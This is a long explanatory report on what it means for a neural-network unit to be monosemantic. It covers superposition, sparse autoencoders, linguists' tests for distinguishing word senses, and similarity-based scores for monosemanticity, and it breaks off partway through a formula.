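# What it means for a neural network feature to have one meaning

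## Features, neurons and the search for units with one meaning

A part of an artificial neural network is *monosemantic* if it has one meaning and *polysemantic* if it has several unrelated ones. Both terms are used in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks work by breaking them into pieces a person can understand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, but it produces no explanation of how the network does it. If each piece stood for one thing, researchers could read the network somewhat as a programmer reads code whose variables have sensible names.

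The plan requires telling when a piece of a network has one meaning, and researchers have not agreed on how to do that. They use at least four tests, and the same piece can pass one test and fail another. In this report, a *unit* is any piece whose meaning is in question, whatever its size or shape.

### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, and in many designs applies a simple function to each sum, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A *neuron* computes one of these sums, and the number it outputs is its *activation* on that input. When the activation is high, researchers say the neuron fires.

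InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has thousands of neurons, and people can work out what some of them respond to by inspecting them. *Zoom In*, an essay from OpenAI (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), describes a family of neurons that each fire for curves at a particular angle. It gives seven arguments for this interpretation. For one of them, the researchers rotated the pictures that made a curve neuron fire, and found that it gradually stopped firing while the neuron for the next angle started.

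Neuron 55 in a later layer, mixed4e, is harder to assign a single meaning. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had studied it in *Feature Visualization* (2017) by starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. They made several images at once and added a term to the calculation that pushed the images to differ from one another. The resulting images showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* lists cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars as what the neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that it detects some subtle feature common to cats and cars, such as a curve or sheen, because the generated images contain recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. That is good evidence, though not conclusive. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues concede that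 they cannot entirely rule out a deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they find it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things.

A neuron with several meanings makes it hard to trace how a network computes. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections between meanings, and nobody can examine those connections separately.

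A unit could also be a *direction* rather than a single neuron. In a layer with 512 neurons, the activations on one input are 512 numbers, which together give a point in *activation space*. This space has 512 dimensions, one for each neuron. A direction in it gives each neuron a coefficient, such as 1 for neuron 3, 2 for neuron 40, −0.1 for neuron 71 and 0 for the rest. To find how strongly an input points in that direction, a researcher multiplies each neuron's activation by its coefficient and adds up the results.

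Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the layer. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that one could multiply the embeddings by any invertible matrix, undo this in the next weights, and have exactly the same model with different axes. There is therefore no reason to expect any single axis of an embedding to mean anything, though directions still can. For example, the embedding for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" gives roughly the one for "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. By contrast, a ReLU acts on each neuron in its layer separately, which makes meaningful properties more likely to line up with neurons, though many still don't.

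### The words and their history

In 2017 the cat-and-car neuron had no technical label. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote of neurons that represent "strange mixtures of ideas" and doubted that neurons were the right semantic units. *Zoom In* later supplied the word "polysemantic" and defined a polysemantic feature in its glossary as one that responds to multiple unrelated latent variables, or underlying factors in the input. The opposite term at that time was "pure".

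The same glossary separates polysemantic units from a neuron that fires for dog heads in any pose. InceptionV1 has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, and a later neuron responds to both. The inputs of that neuron also fall into distinct cases, but the cases belong together. So the definition rests heavily on "unrelated", and the glossary offers no measure of it. (Linguists might also quarrel with the choice of word, since for them polysemy means related senses, and unrelated ones make a homonym.)

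"Monosemantic" replaced "pure" in 2022, when *Toy Models* (Elhage and colleagues) contrasted neurons that respond to a single feature with neurons that respond to many unrelated ones. By then much of the work had moved to language models, where neurons with unrelated meanings seemed to be a bigger problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with about 307,000 neurons. The later GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. That count depends partly on GPT-4's skill at explaining, so it doesn't measure how many neurons are monosemantic, but it is far lower than one would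 expect if each neuron represented one concept.

Bricken and colleagues named monosemanticity as a goal in their paper's title. They also changed how the word was used by treating having one meaning as a matter of degree. They searched among directions in activation space for a "more monosemantic unit of analysis" than the neuron.

### Superposition

*Zoom In* describes a case that suggests why training produces neurons with several meanings. One neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than having its own neuron. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two do not appear together, and the arrangement leaves more neurons free to represent other features.

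Olah and colleagues named this phenomenon *superposition*, and *Toy Models* developed it into a general hypothesis. On this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and keeping the directions nearly perpendicular. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, an active feature makes others look slightly active too, an effect called interference. Interference is low if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Few features are then active at once, and a function like the ReLU can cut off the small false signals.

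Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. The trained network kept only the two most important features when all five were always active, but stored all five when each was absent 90 percent of the time. They say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

If a layer does store its features this way, most neurons will be polysemantic, since there are too few for each feature to have its own. But superposition is a proposed explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe, and polysemanticity can occur without it. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Every input contains exactly one of four features, A, B, C or D, equally often, and each feature is followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts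 the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise divides its probability equally among three words, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its probability equally between two words. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, which is lower, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

The example came out of the Anthropic researchers' failed attempt to design networks whose neurons would be monosemantic from the start. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues changed the activation function, after which a person could quickly find a clear meaning for 60 percent of neurons, up from 35 percent. They also found signs that the change had made other features harder to find. Later attempts eliminated superposition by forcing the activations to be extremely sparse, but the neurons were still polysemantic.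 Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach was not viable for language models.

### Sparse autoencoders

The alternative is to leave the network as it is and look for better units afterwards. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*. In symbols:

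**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **x** is the list of activations on one input, and **b**, the bias, is a fixed list that stays the same for every input. The direction of latent *i* is **d**ᵢ, a list of the same length as **x**, scaled so that only its direction matters. The number fᵢ(**x**) is the activation of latent *i* on this input, and for most latents on most inputs it should be zero. To compute it, the SAE subtracts a bias from **x**, takes a weighted sum of the result, adds a second bias and applies a ReLU:

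fᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(Wₑ(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**ₑ)ᵢ

Wₑ is the weight matrix, and **b**_d and **b**ₑ are biases. Because of the ReLU, each latent is either off (zero) or on to some degree (positive).

Training minimises the sum of the squared difference between **x** and its reconstruction and a penalty proportional to the total activation of the latents. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than neurons allows infinitely many ways of writing the same **x**, and it favours those in which few latents are active. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion lists of activations, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 most closely. They deliberately avoided some stronger mathematical methods because they were concerned that these might recover features the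 model itself cannot access.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few latents. The training objective doesn't measure meaning, so researchers hope that units with one meaning will emerge as a by-product, and then have to check whether they did. Bricken and colleagues ask that a person be able to describe when each latent is active, that its effects on later layers fit that description, and that the latents together account for a good part of what the layer does. They leave open whether the network is really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact. The hope that training will produce units with one meaning has since weakened, because Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) report in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* that SAEs that reconstruct activations accurately from few latents often fail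 to learn monosemantic representations.

### What counts as a feature

All of this depends on the word "feature", which roughly means a basic building block of what a network represents. The field has never agreed on a more precise definition. *Toy Models*, by Elhage and colleagues, considers three working definitions and finds fault with each.

Defining a feature as any function of the input seems too broad. *Zoom In* used a similar definition, a rule that assigns one number to every input. Under this definition, "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", though it seems plainly to be a mixture of two. The definition also doesn't account for the observation that first led people to talk about features, which is that certain properties recur across models.

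A feature could also be defined as a property that humans can understand. This definition fits the usual examples, such as floppy ears or the colour red, but it excludes anything a network has learned that humans have not yet discovered. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could well rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has described.

Elhage and colleagues wrote with a stranger definition in mind, that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify, since neurons that detect them appear in many vision models. If a property now shows up only in polysemantic neurons, the researchers hope that a larger model would give it a neuron of its own. They admit that the definition is slightly circular and advise against settling on one too early. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher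 at Google DeepMind, objects in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that this definition assumes the input divides into such properties and that a large enough network would represent each of them in a single place. The definition is also hard to apply because nobody can say how large the network must be.

Another complaint applies whichever definition one picks. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams collected passages from *Zoom In* and *Toy Models* and found that both use "feature" for two different kinds of thing. In *Zoom In*, weights connect features, so features must be inside the network, but elsewhere in the essay they include dog heads, which are out in the world. Philosophers have separate words for the two. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal thing that represents something, and the *content* is what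 it represents. The lines on a map are vehicles, and the territory is the content. Monosemanticity means that one vehicle has one content, which is difficult even to state when "feature" can mean either.

### Three questions inside "one meaning"

The question of whether a unit has one meaning combines at least three questions. One is what carries the meaning, since a conclusion about neurons doesn't settle the question for directions or latents. Neuron 55 has several meanings, but a direction in its layer that combines several neurons might respond to cat faces alone.

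If someone finds that direction, what makes it mean *cat face* rather than *whiskers* or *cat-shaped thing*, when all of these tend to occur together? *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists possible answers: the inputs that activate the vehicle (here, the direction), the behaviour it leads to, the examples the network trained on, or its relations to other vehicles. These can give different answers, since a direction that activates for whiskers might still cause the network to output "cat".

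A remaining question is the *grain*, or how finely to count meanings. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, whether "greyhound" is simpler, and whether English has any monosemantic words at all. SAEs raise the same difficulty in practice. Depending on the experimenter's choices, the same activations can be divided into fewer, coarser latents or more numerous, finer ones, which is called feature splitting. Many researchers treat it as a defect because they assume there is one true decomposition. Williams and colleagues doubt this assumption. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which of them is the real level, and the best division of a network may likewise depend on what the researcher wants to explain or control. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that whether a unit has one meaning also depends on the researcher's purpose.

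Existing definitions of monosemanticity answer these questions differently, and often answer only one or two of them. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) counts five criteria in current use. One of them, that a short description in ordinary language fits the unit's behaviour, sits close to the idea of matching a human concept. The other four give the main definitions:

- A unit has one meaning if the inputs that activate it are alike.
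- A unit has one meaning if it fires when a particular human concept is present and stays quiet when it is absent.
- A unit has one meaning if it is a single direction, separate from the others, that does not divide into smaller parts.
- A unit has one meaning if it plays one causal role in the network's computation.

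## How linguists tell one sense from several

All four definitions need a way to tell one meaning from two. Linguists have the same problem with words. They have devised several tests for it and know a good deal about how those tests fail.

### Homonymy, polysemy and generality

"Bat" can refer to a flying animal or to the thing a cricketer holds. The two meanings are unrelated, and English uses the same form for both by accident. Linguists call this *homonymy*. "Newspaper" can refer to a copy that someone left on the train or to the company that published it. The copy can get wet and the company can go bankrupt, so these are different things, but they are obviously connected, which makes this a case of *polysemy*. "Cousin" can refer to a man or a woman, but it has a single broad sense, the child of a parent's sibling, that doesn't specify sex. Linguists call this *generality*.

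Many linguists say "vagueness" or "lack of specification" where this report says "generality". Paul Kroeger's textbook chapter *Lexical ambiguity* (LibreTexts) uses "vague" only for words like "tall", whose limits nobody can state exactly. Polysemy is by far the most common kind of ambiguity. In *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, Trott and Bergen (2023) cite a count in which about 7 percent of English words are homonyms and about 84 percent have several related senses.

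Being able to describe two ways of taking a sentence does not show that it has two senses, as Zwicky and Sadock (1975) warn in *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" leaves open whether the sister is older or younger than the speaker, and whether she is left-handed, but nobody concludes that it has a separate reading for each possibility. "They saw her duck" does have two readings, one about a bird and one about a sudden movement.

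The line between several senses and one broad sense matters for dictionaries, translation and law. Mandarin has five words for relatives whom English speakers call uncles, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language, has 25 verbs for carrying things, including one for carrying between the teeth and one for carrying on a plate. If every such distinction made a separate sense, English dictionaries would be very long. Kroeger treats "uncle" and "carry" as general, each with one broad sense. Translators who overlook a real ambiguity can mistranslate, and he mentions a Chinese restaurant whose menu offered "deep-fried enema" because the Chinese word for a kind of sausage has another sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity mentions a legal case, *Smith v. United States*, where the question was whether a penalty for using a firearm in a crime applied to someone who had traded one for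 drugs.

The border between homonymy and polysemy depends on what makes two senses related. Most dictionaries go by history, but speakers often don't know the history. Trott and Bergen give the example of "flour" and "flower", which few people would now guess are connected. Both come from one French word that meant a blossom and also the choicest part of something, and they shared a spelling until the eighteenth century. Another test is whether speakers feel that the senses are related, but speakers disagree, as Liu (2025) points out in *Polysemy and Philosophy*. Relatedness also comes in degrees, so some linguists put homonymy, polysemy and generality on a single scale.

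### Three kinds of test

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine proposed that a word has more than one sense if it can be clearly true and clearly false of the same thing. Geeraerts, in *Sense individuation*, applies this test to "port". A bottle of Sandeman is a port (the wine) and is not a port (a harbour). The test also works on whole sentences. Suppose Ferrell's doctor has forbidden him alcohol but told him to have a glass of water every night. Someone who knows about the water can truthfully say that Ferrell has a drink before bed, and someone who knows about the alcohol ban can truthfully deny it, so "drink" has two senses. By contrast, "She is my cousin and she is not my cousin" is a contradiction, so "cousin" does not pass the test. Kroeger notes that natural-sounding examples for this test are often hard to find.

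Other tests rely on grammar. In "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes", "so did" stands in for "arrived with a pike", and "pike" must have the same sense for both women. They may both have brought a fish or both a medieval weapon, but the sentence cannot mean that one brought a fish and the other a weapon, except as a joke. In "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick", however, Tom may have raised his left hand and Dick his right. Mixed readings like this are available if the word is general, but not if it has two senses. Kilgarriff (1997) gives both examples in *I don't believe in word senses* and considers this one of the more successful tests.

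A single use of a word can also apply to two phrases. "Mary and her visa expired on the same day" sounds like a pun because Mary and the visa need different senses of "expired". Linguists call this effect *zeugma* and take it as evidence that the word has more than one sense.

The definitional test goes back to Aristotle. A word has one sense if a single definition covers everything the word applies to and still separates it from other words. Geeraerts observes that "sweet fortified wine from Portugal" covers both vintage and blended port, so the two kinds of wine do not need separate senses. "Port" does need a second definition for harbours, because a definition broad enough to cover both the wine and the harbour, such as "thing", would not distinguish ports from anything else.

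### Where the tests give different answers

All these tests agree on "port" and "cousin", but *Vagueness's puzzles, polysemy's vagaries* (Geeraerts, 1993) showed that they can contradict one another. "Dog", for example, can mean any member of the species or only a male. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" makes sense, while "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" does not, so by the truth test "dog" has two senses and "lion" has one. But "dog" has only one sense by the definitional test, because male dogs are a subset of dogs and one definition covers them all.

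The ellipsis test cannot show whether "dog" has one sense or two, as Zwicky and Sadock explained. Suppose that the speaker saw a male dog and Harold saw a bitch. "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" is then true with "dog" in its broad sense both times. Whenever one sense includes the other, the broad sense makes every combination acceptable, so the word looks general whether or not it is. The result is therefore no evidence against a second sense. The conflict between the truth test and the definitional test is more serious, because both work as intended. Speakers can contrast the two uses of "dog", which suggests two senses, but one definition covers both uses, which suggests a single sense.

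The same test can also give different results in different settings. The linguist George Lakoff, who introduced the "so did" test in 1970, thought that "hit" had an intentional and an accidental sense, because "John hit the wall and so did Fred" sounds wrong if only one of them meant to do it. Two years later, Catlin and Catlin pointed out a setting where the sentence is fine: John stumbles over his vacuum cleaner and bangs his head on the wall, and Fred comically imitates him. Small changes in wording can also change the result. "Judy's dissertation is thought provoking and yellowed with age" is odd, but "Judy's dissertation is *still* thought provoking *though* yellowed with age" sounds natural.

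Trott and Bergen discuss David Tuggy's example of the word "paint". If one person is painting a portrait and Ben is painting stripes on a road, it sounds strange to say that both are painting, which suggests that the word has two senses. Yet the portraitist can say that when she is painting she tries to get the colour on evenly, and that Jane, who paints the stripes, does too. This suggests that the word has only one sense.

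Alan Cruse, another linguist, built a chain of sentences with "like". John likes blondes and racehorses, racehorses and fast cars, cars and elegant clothes, and so on through expensive aftershave and vintage port to marshmallows. Each pair of neighbours combines without oddity, but "John likes blondes and marshmallows" is awkward. If A has the same sense as B, and B the same as C, then A should have the same sense as C. The test results do not follow this pattern, so they cannot sort the uses of "like" into separate senses. Cruse concluded that it is meaningless to ask how many senses there are.

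Kilgarriff raises further complaints:

- The two uses must fit into the same grammatical frame, so the test is no help in deciding whether "eat" has the same meaning in "John ate the apple" and "John ate".
- An investigator who tries harder to invent a suitable context will find more acceptable crossed readings, which biases the result towards generality.
- An odd sentence may be odd because of something that happens after the listener has looked up the word, when he or she is working out what the speaker could be talking about.
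- Informants disagree with one another, and the same informant may accept a crossed reading in one sentence and reject it in the next.

He grants that the test does tolerably well on words everyone already agrees about, but he sees no evidence that it helps with disputed words, the only ones for which anybody needs a test. Trott and Bergen reply that a distinction can be real even if it is hard to detect, and that linguists may just need better tests or a better way of weighing the existing ones. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether a disputed word has one sense or several.

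### Heavy and well argued

A book can be heavy and well argued. "Heavy" describes the physical object and "well argued" describes its contents, yet the combination doesn't sound like a pun. Linguists call this *copredication*. Liu gives the similar example of a lunch that was delicious but took a long time, where "delicious" describes the food and "took a long time" describes the event. The same construction fails in "The chicken is chirpy and delicious". "Newspaper" allows some combinations but not others. "The newspaper has decided to change its size" sounds natural, although the company decides and the copies change size, but "The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" does not.

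Some philosophers explain the good sentences by saying that "book" has one sense and refers to an object with a physical part and an informational part. They then have to say how to count such objects, since a shelf with three copies of the same novel seems to hold three books in one way and one book in another. David Liebesman and Ofra Magidor also think "book" has a single sense in these sentences, but that it refers to an ordinary physical book or an ordinary informational one, depending on the context. On their view, the properties are flexible, since different kinds of object can have the same property in different ways.

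Others accept that two senses are involved and try to explain why nobody notices. Marina Ortega-Andrés and Agustín Vicente propose that closely related senses become active together, so selecting one does not suppress the rest. Liu objects that this would make too many sentences acceptable. For example, "The school caught fire when celebrating students' graduation" is acceptable but "The school caught fire when visiting the museum" is odd, although both seem to combine the building with the people in it. Liu instead ties acceptability to the perceptual representations people use to understand the sentence.

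None of these accounts is generally accepted, and until one is, the absence of a pun is weak evidence that a word has only one sense.

### Separate senses or a core meaning

The number of senses a word has may depend on how speakers store its meanings. On one account, they store each sense separately, much as a dictionary lists them. "Pet chicken" and "roast chicken" then involve different stored senses, just as "river bank" and "financial bank" do. The best argument for this account is that the relations between senses are often unpredictable. Even the regular patterns have gaps. English speakers use "hammer", "comb" and "rake" as verbs for using those tools, but not "scalpel" or "tweezers", so Kroeger concludes that speakers have to learn which of the possible senses exist. The usual objection is that so many words are polysemous that the list of stored senses would be enormous.

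In the rival account, people store one core meaning and work out the rest from context. Charles Ruhl defended a version of it in *On Monosemy* (1989), and James Pustejovsky's theory of the "generative lexicon" is a more formal one. Pustejovsky supposes that people also store rules for extending meanings, somewhat like rules of grammar. For example, "bake" always refers to changing something by heating it, but baking a potato only changes the potato, while baking a cake creates a cake. The difference comes from the verb's object, so people don't need to store two meanings for "bake". The account is attractive because it leaves people with fewer meanings to store, and it also explains why the same extensions occur in many words.

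Geeraerts doubts that separating the readings people store from those they derive tells us how many senses a word has. "A cup of" requires a liquid, so a listener who knows only solid chocolate could work out that "a cup of chocolate" is a drink. But the drink is still a different reading from the solid, whether people store it or derive it. We have to know which readings exist before we can ask which of them people derive. A derived reading can also become a stored one. "Corn" was once a word for grain in general, and listeners in each country took it to mean the main local crop. With repetition, the local meaning became a separate sense, wheat in England and maize in the United States.

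A word's core meaning may be hard to find. A definition general enough to fit every use of the word may no longer distinguish it from other words. For example, defining "port" as "a thing" covers both the harbor and the wine, but it also fits many other nouns.

### What the experiments found

Psychologists have tested these accounts by measuring how people process words. In a lexical decision task, participants see a string of letters and decide as fast as possible whether it is a word. Earlier studies had reported that people recognise words with many meanings, such as "ring", faster than words with few, such as "hotel". Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson re-examined this finding in *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity* (2000). Their later paper, *Making Sense of Semantic Ambiguity* (2002), reports three experiments which suggest that competition between an ambiguous word's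 meanings slows recognition, while rich information about its meaning speeds it up. This competition affects homonyms, and in several studies people recognised them more slowly than polysemous words. That is evidence against the view that people store related senses in exactly the same way as unrelated ones.

Priming experiments measure whether one word makes another easier to recognise. "Bank" on its own primes both "river" and "money". In a sentence that fits only one of its meanings, both are active for a moment, but within 50 to 200 milliseconds only the meaning that fits remains active. John Williams (1992) tested "firm", which can mean solid or strict. He found no priming of "strict" when the context required "solid", but "solid" was still primed when the context required "strict"; he tested delays of up to 850 milliseconds. The central sense appears to stay active when people use the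 other one, which is hard to explain if the two senses are independent entries.

Devorah Klein and Gregory Murphy (2001) found evidence against the theory that people use one core meaning for all of a word's related senses. Their participants saw phrases such as "wrapping paper" and later had to recognise the repeated word in a new phrase. They did better if the new phrase kept the sense, as in "shredded paper", than if it switched to a related one, as in "liberal paper". Switching between related senses also made participants less accurate at judging whether phrases were meaningful. If people used the same core meaning every time, a switch should not matter. But a defender of core meanings can answer that applying a rule to derive each sense takes effort, and Trott and Bergen accept that these results do not rule out this version of the theory.

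Part of the disagreement comes from treating all polysemy alike. *Making sense of word senses* (Klepousniotou, Titone and Romero, 2008) reused Klein and Murphy's method and found that comprehension depended on how much a word's senses overlapped. Distantly related senses, including many that began as metaphors, tend to behave like homonyms. *The Truth About Chickens and Bats*, published in *Psychological Science*, tested whether people avoid ambiguous descriptions of pictures. It found evidence both for core meanings that context modifies and for senses that people memorise separately.

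A more radical theory has no stored senses and treats each use of a word as a position in a continuous space of meanings. Trott and Bergen compared it with the alternatives in two experiments, using language models to measure the distance between two uses of a word. Distance mattered, but so did whether the two uses fell on different sides of a sense boundary. If meaning were purely continuous, only distance should have mattered. The theory that fitted best has both a continuous space and distinct senses within it.

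### Counting senses for a purpose

Kilgarriff argues that a word has no fixed number of senses. He took his title from a remark by the lexicographer Sue Atkins, who had similar doubts. Hanks, also a lexicographer, raised the same question in *Do Word Meanings Exist?* (2000), after more than thirty years of writing and editing definitions.

Their doubts come from seeing how dictionaries are made. A lexicographer looks up a word in a large collection of texts, sorts the examples into similar groups, works out what the examples in each group share, and then writes the definitions. A group becomes a dictionary sense if it is frequent enough and if readers could not easily guess it from the word's other uses. Each dictionary sets its own thresholds for both.

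Kilgarriff found 715 examples of the apparently simple word "handbag" in the British National Corpus. About 97 percent referred to ordinary handbags. In others the handbag was a weapon, often Margaret Thatcher's, and a football manager described a scuffle between players as "handbags at 10 paces". Nobody would understand "briefcases at ten paces" the same way, so this use depends on the word itself, not only on what people know about bags. Around 1990, "handbag" was also a kind of club music. General dictionaries leave these uses out because they are rare and space is short, but a dictionary for music journalists of the 1990s would have had to include the musical one.

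Even general dictionaries differ about how many senses common words have. In the mid-1990s the COBUILD dictionary gave "knife" separate senses for the weapon and the piece of cutlery, while Longman's gave a single sense for anything with a blade. Neither dictionary is wrong, because Longman's definition covers all knives and COBUILD's division explains why a diner with a penknife in his pocket can complain that he hasn't got a knife.

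The experiments are some evidence against this position, since they suggest that at least some boundaries between senses exist in people's minds and affect how they understand words. But the experiments do not provide a standard list of senses. Kilgarriff had already noted that priming results vary too much from word to word and person to person to be a practical way to count senses. Geeraerts adds that different methods may sort the same uses into different groups, and he leaves open whether the methods measure one thing called meaning or several.

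The number of senses a word has depends on the test used and the purpose of the count. The choice of test and purpose hardly matters for homonyms such as "pike", because almost anyone reading a sentence containing the word needs to know whether it means a fish or a weapon. For "dog", "book" and "knife", the choice can change the count, so a claim that one of these words has a single sense is incomplete unless the speaker states both.

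## One meaning as similar activating inputs

The simplest of the four definitions is that a unit has one meaning if the inputs that activate it are alike. People who call neuron 55 polysemantic after looking at its pictures are already using this definition, because they are reacting to how different cats and cars look.

Comparing activating inputs is attractive mainly because it needs no list of labels. A researcher can compare the inputs that activate a unit without first guessing what the unit stands for, which could be something no language has a word for. Other scores require concept labels or a written explanation of each unit, and these take work to produce for an SAE with tens of thousands of latents.

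### Scoring neurons when the features are known

An early measure comes from networks whose features the researchers had invented themselves. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, generated artificial data with 512 features, of which about eight were present in a typical input. They compressed each input into 64 numbers and trained small networks to recover the features. To score a neuron, they turned on one feature at a time and divided the neuron's strongest response by the sum of its responses:

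r = maxⱼ h(Fⱼ) / Σⱼ max(0, h(Fⱼ))

Here h(Fⱼ) is the neuron's activation when only feature *j* is present, and negative activations count as zero in the sum. (A tiny constant in the denominator, left out here, prevents division by zero if the neuron never fires.) A neuron that responds to three features with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 scores 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. If the responses are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it scores 0.9. Jermyn and colleagues generally called a neuron monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999, though they say the exact threshold is arbitrary.

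In one experiment, toy networks trained at different learning rates could do the same task equally well with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and five had two. At least in these toy networks, you can't tell from good performance whether the neurons each have one meaning.

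Computing the ratio requires knowing all the features in advance, which nobody does for a real network. The ratio also doesn't account for how the features are related. If spaniels and terriers were separate features, a neuron that responded equally to both would score 0.5, the same as one that responded equally to cats and cars.

### The MonoSemanticity score

Without a list of features, researchers have to compare the inputs themselves. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a way to do this for units that respond to images. They use an image encoder, a separate network that turns each picture into a list of numbers called its embedding. The similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The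 researchers also rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The MonoSemanticity score is then an average of the similarities, in which pairs of pictures that both activate the unit strongly count the most:

MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images *n* and *m*, aₙ is the rescaled activation on image *n*, and sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. The formula printed in the original paper divides by the number of pairs, but that would push the score of any rarely active unit towards zero, which doesn't fit the high scores the paper reports.

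Suppose a unit has rescaled activations of 1, 1 and 0.1 on three images. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third. The score is (0.8 + 0.01 + 0.01) / (1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.68. A plain average of the three similarities is about 0.33.

Pach and colleagues applied the score to CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match images with captions, and used another network, DINOv2, as the encoder. The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 in every layer they tested. The best SAE latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the size and type of SAE. The gap between the averages was smaller, with the neurons at 0.0135 and the latents between 0.03 and 0.23.

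To check the score against human judgment, the researchers showed people two sets of 16 images, each containing the images that most activated one unit, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each of 1,000 such questions, and the majority chose the set with the higher score 79 percent of the time. Agreement with the score was only a little better than chance when the two sets' scores were close, and above 90 percent when they were far apart. This is good evidence that the score measures visual similarity as people see it, but weaker evidence about meaning, because the question asked about similarity and participants saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly.

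CLIP's neurons may score very low because they are never really off, which is different from each having several unrelated meanings. A neuron can take negative as well as positive values, so after rescaling, an ordinary image may land near the middle of the range and count towards the average. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a unit which fires equally on everything scores the average similarity of the whole dataset. CLIP's neurons probably score close to that average, since their scores hardly vary around 0.0135.

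The same paper applied the score to SAEs trained on Earth embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise places. It compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose dictionary directions stayed frozen during training. On embeddings from Google's AlphaEarth model, the frozen SAEs reached 83 to 87 percent of the ordinary SAEs' score, counting the score of a unit that fires equally everywhere as zero. A high score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions, unless it is clearly higher than the scores of both the frozen SAEs and the unit that fires equally everywhere.

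### Dropping the encoder

The score depends heavily on the encoder. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a version of CLIP, the average score for the same neurons rose from 0.0135 to about 0.48. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) attributes this kind of inflation to *anisotropy*, the tendency of some encoders' embeddings to crowd together in one part of the space. In the paper's tests, pairs of images had an average similarity of 0.52 under CLIP and 0.07 under DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2.

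Subtracting the average similarity of the dataset would remove some of this difference. The rankings also seem to depend less on the choice of encoder than the raw numbers do, because scores from the two encoders agreed with the participants in Pach and colleagues' study about equally often. Filus and Pokuciński instead remove the encoder and borrow an idea from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who held that the similarity of two things depends on the features they share and the features that only one of them has.

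In their version, the features are the SAE's own latents. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average in the training data, so each image has a set of active latents. For two images with sets *A* and *B*, the similarity is

|A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|)

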